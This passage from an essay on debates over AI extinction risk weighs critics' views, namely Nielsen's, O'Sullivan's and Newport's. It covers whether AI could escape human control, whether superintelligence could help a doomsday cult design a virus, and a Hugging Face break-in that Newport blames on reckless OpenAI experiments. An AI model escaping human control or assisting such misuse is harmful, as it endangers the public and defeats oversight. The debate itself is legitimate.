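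Nielsen finds explanations based on self-interest "too glib". Many people who worry about superintelligence have given up fortunes they could have made building it, and sceptics who hope to get rich from AI have an even stronger interest in staying alive. More than 1,300 people, including senior staff at the leading Western AI companies, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. That is an odd request if the warnings are only meant to speed up investment. O'Sullivan could answer that established companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Even if he is right about the motives, a warning that profits someone can still be true, as can the fears behind the extinction theories that Sahlins criticizes.

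Nielsen objects to the emphasis on AI as a rival for a different reason. He thinks that people who find it implausible that machines could escape human control may conclude that there is no existential risk. Yet a superintelligence that obeyed its users perfectly could still help a doomsday cult design a virus. He thinks the underlying danger is the power that such a system provides, whoever uses it. The Neanderthal analogy is little help here because it leaves out the possibility that some people would use AI against others.

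Newport returned to the subject in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he disagrees with O'Sullivan, who thinks the story is really about profit. Newport has come to believe that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas explains much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's reckless experiments and wants outside intervention. He expects more such incidents, but not extinction.

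Newport's confidence depends on his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. He writes that the field is many key innovations away from it, if it is possible at all, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He calls the idea that models will program much better versions of themselves a "rhetorical crutch". In his earlier essay, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything much more advanced than basic demonstrations.

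The results from 2026 contradict much of this. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, METR credits AI assistance with most of the company's recent acceleration, and in November an Anthropic employee used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems therefore help build better ones, and they can do far more than simple programs can.

Newport could still be right that superintelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet. Programs and proofs are unusually easy to check, so a system that excels at them may be much worse at running a company or winning an election. But AI systems that can do original mathematics may help find any missing ideas. His doubts are now a weak reason to ignore the analogy, and they don't challenge its logic, because they concern only whether AI will become more capable than humans.
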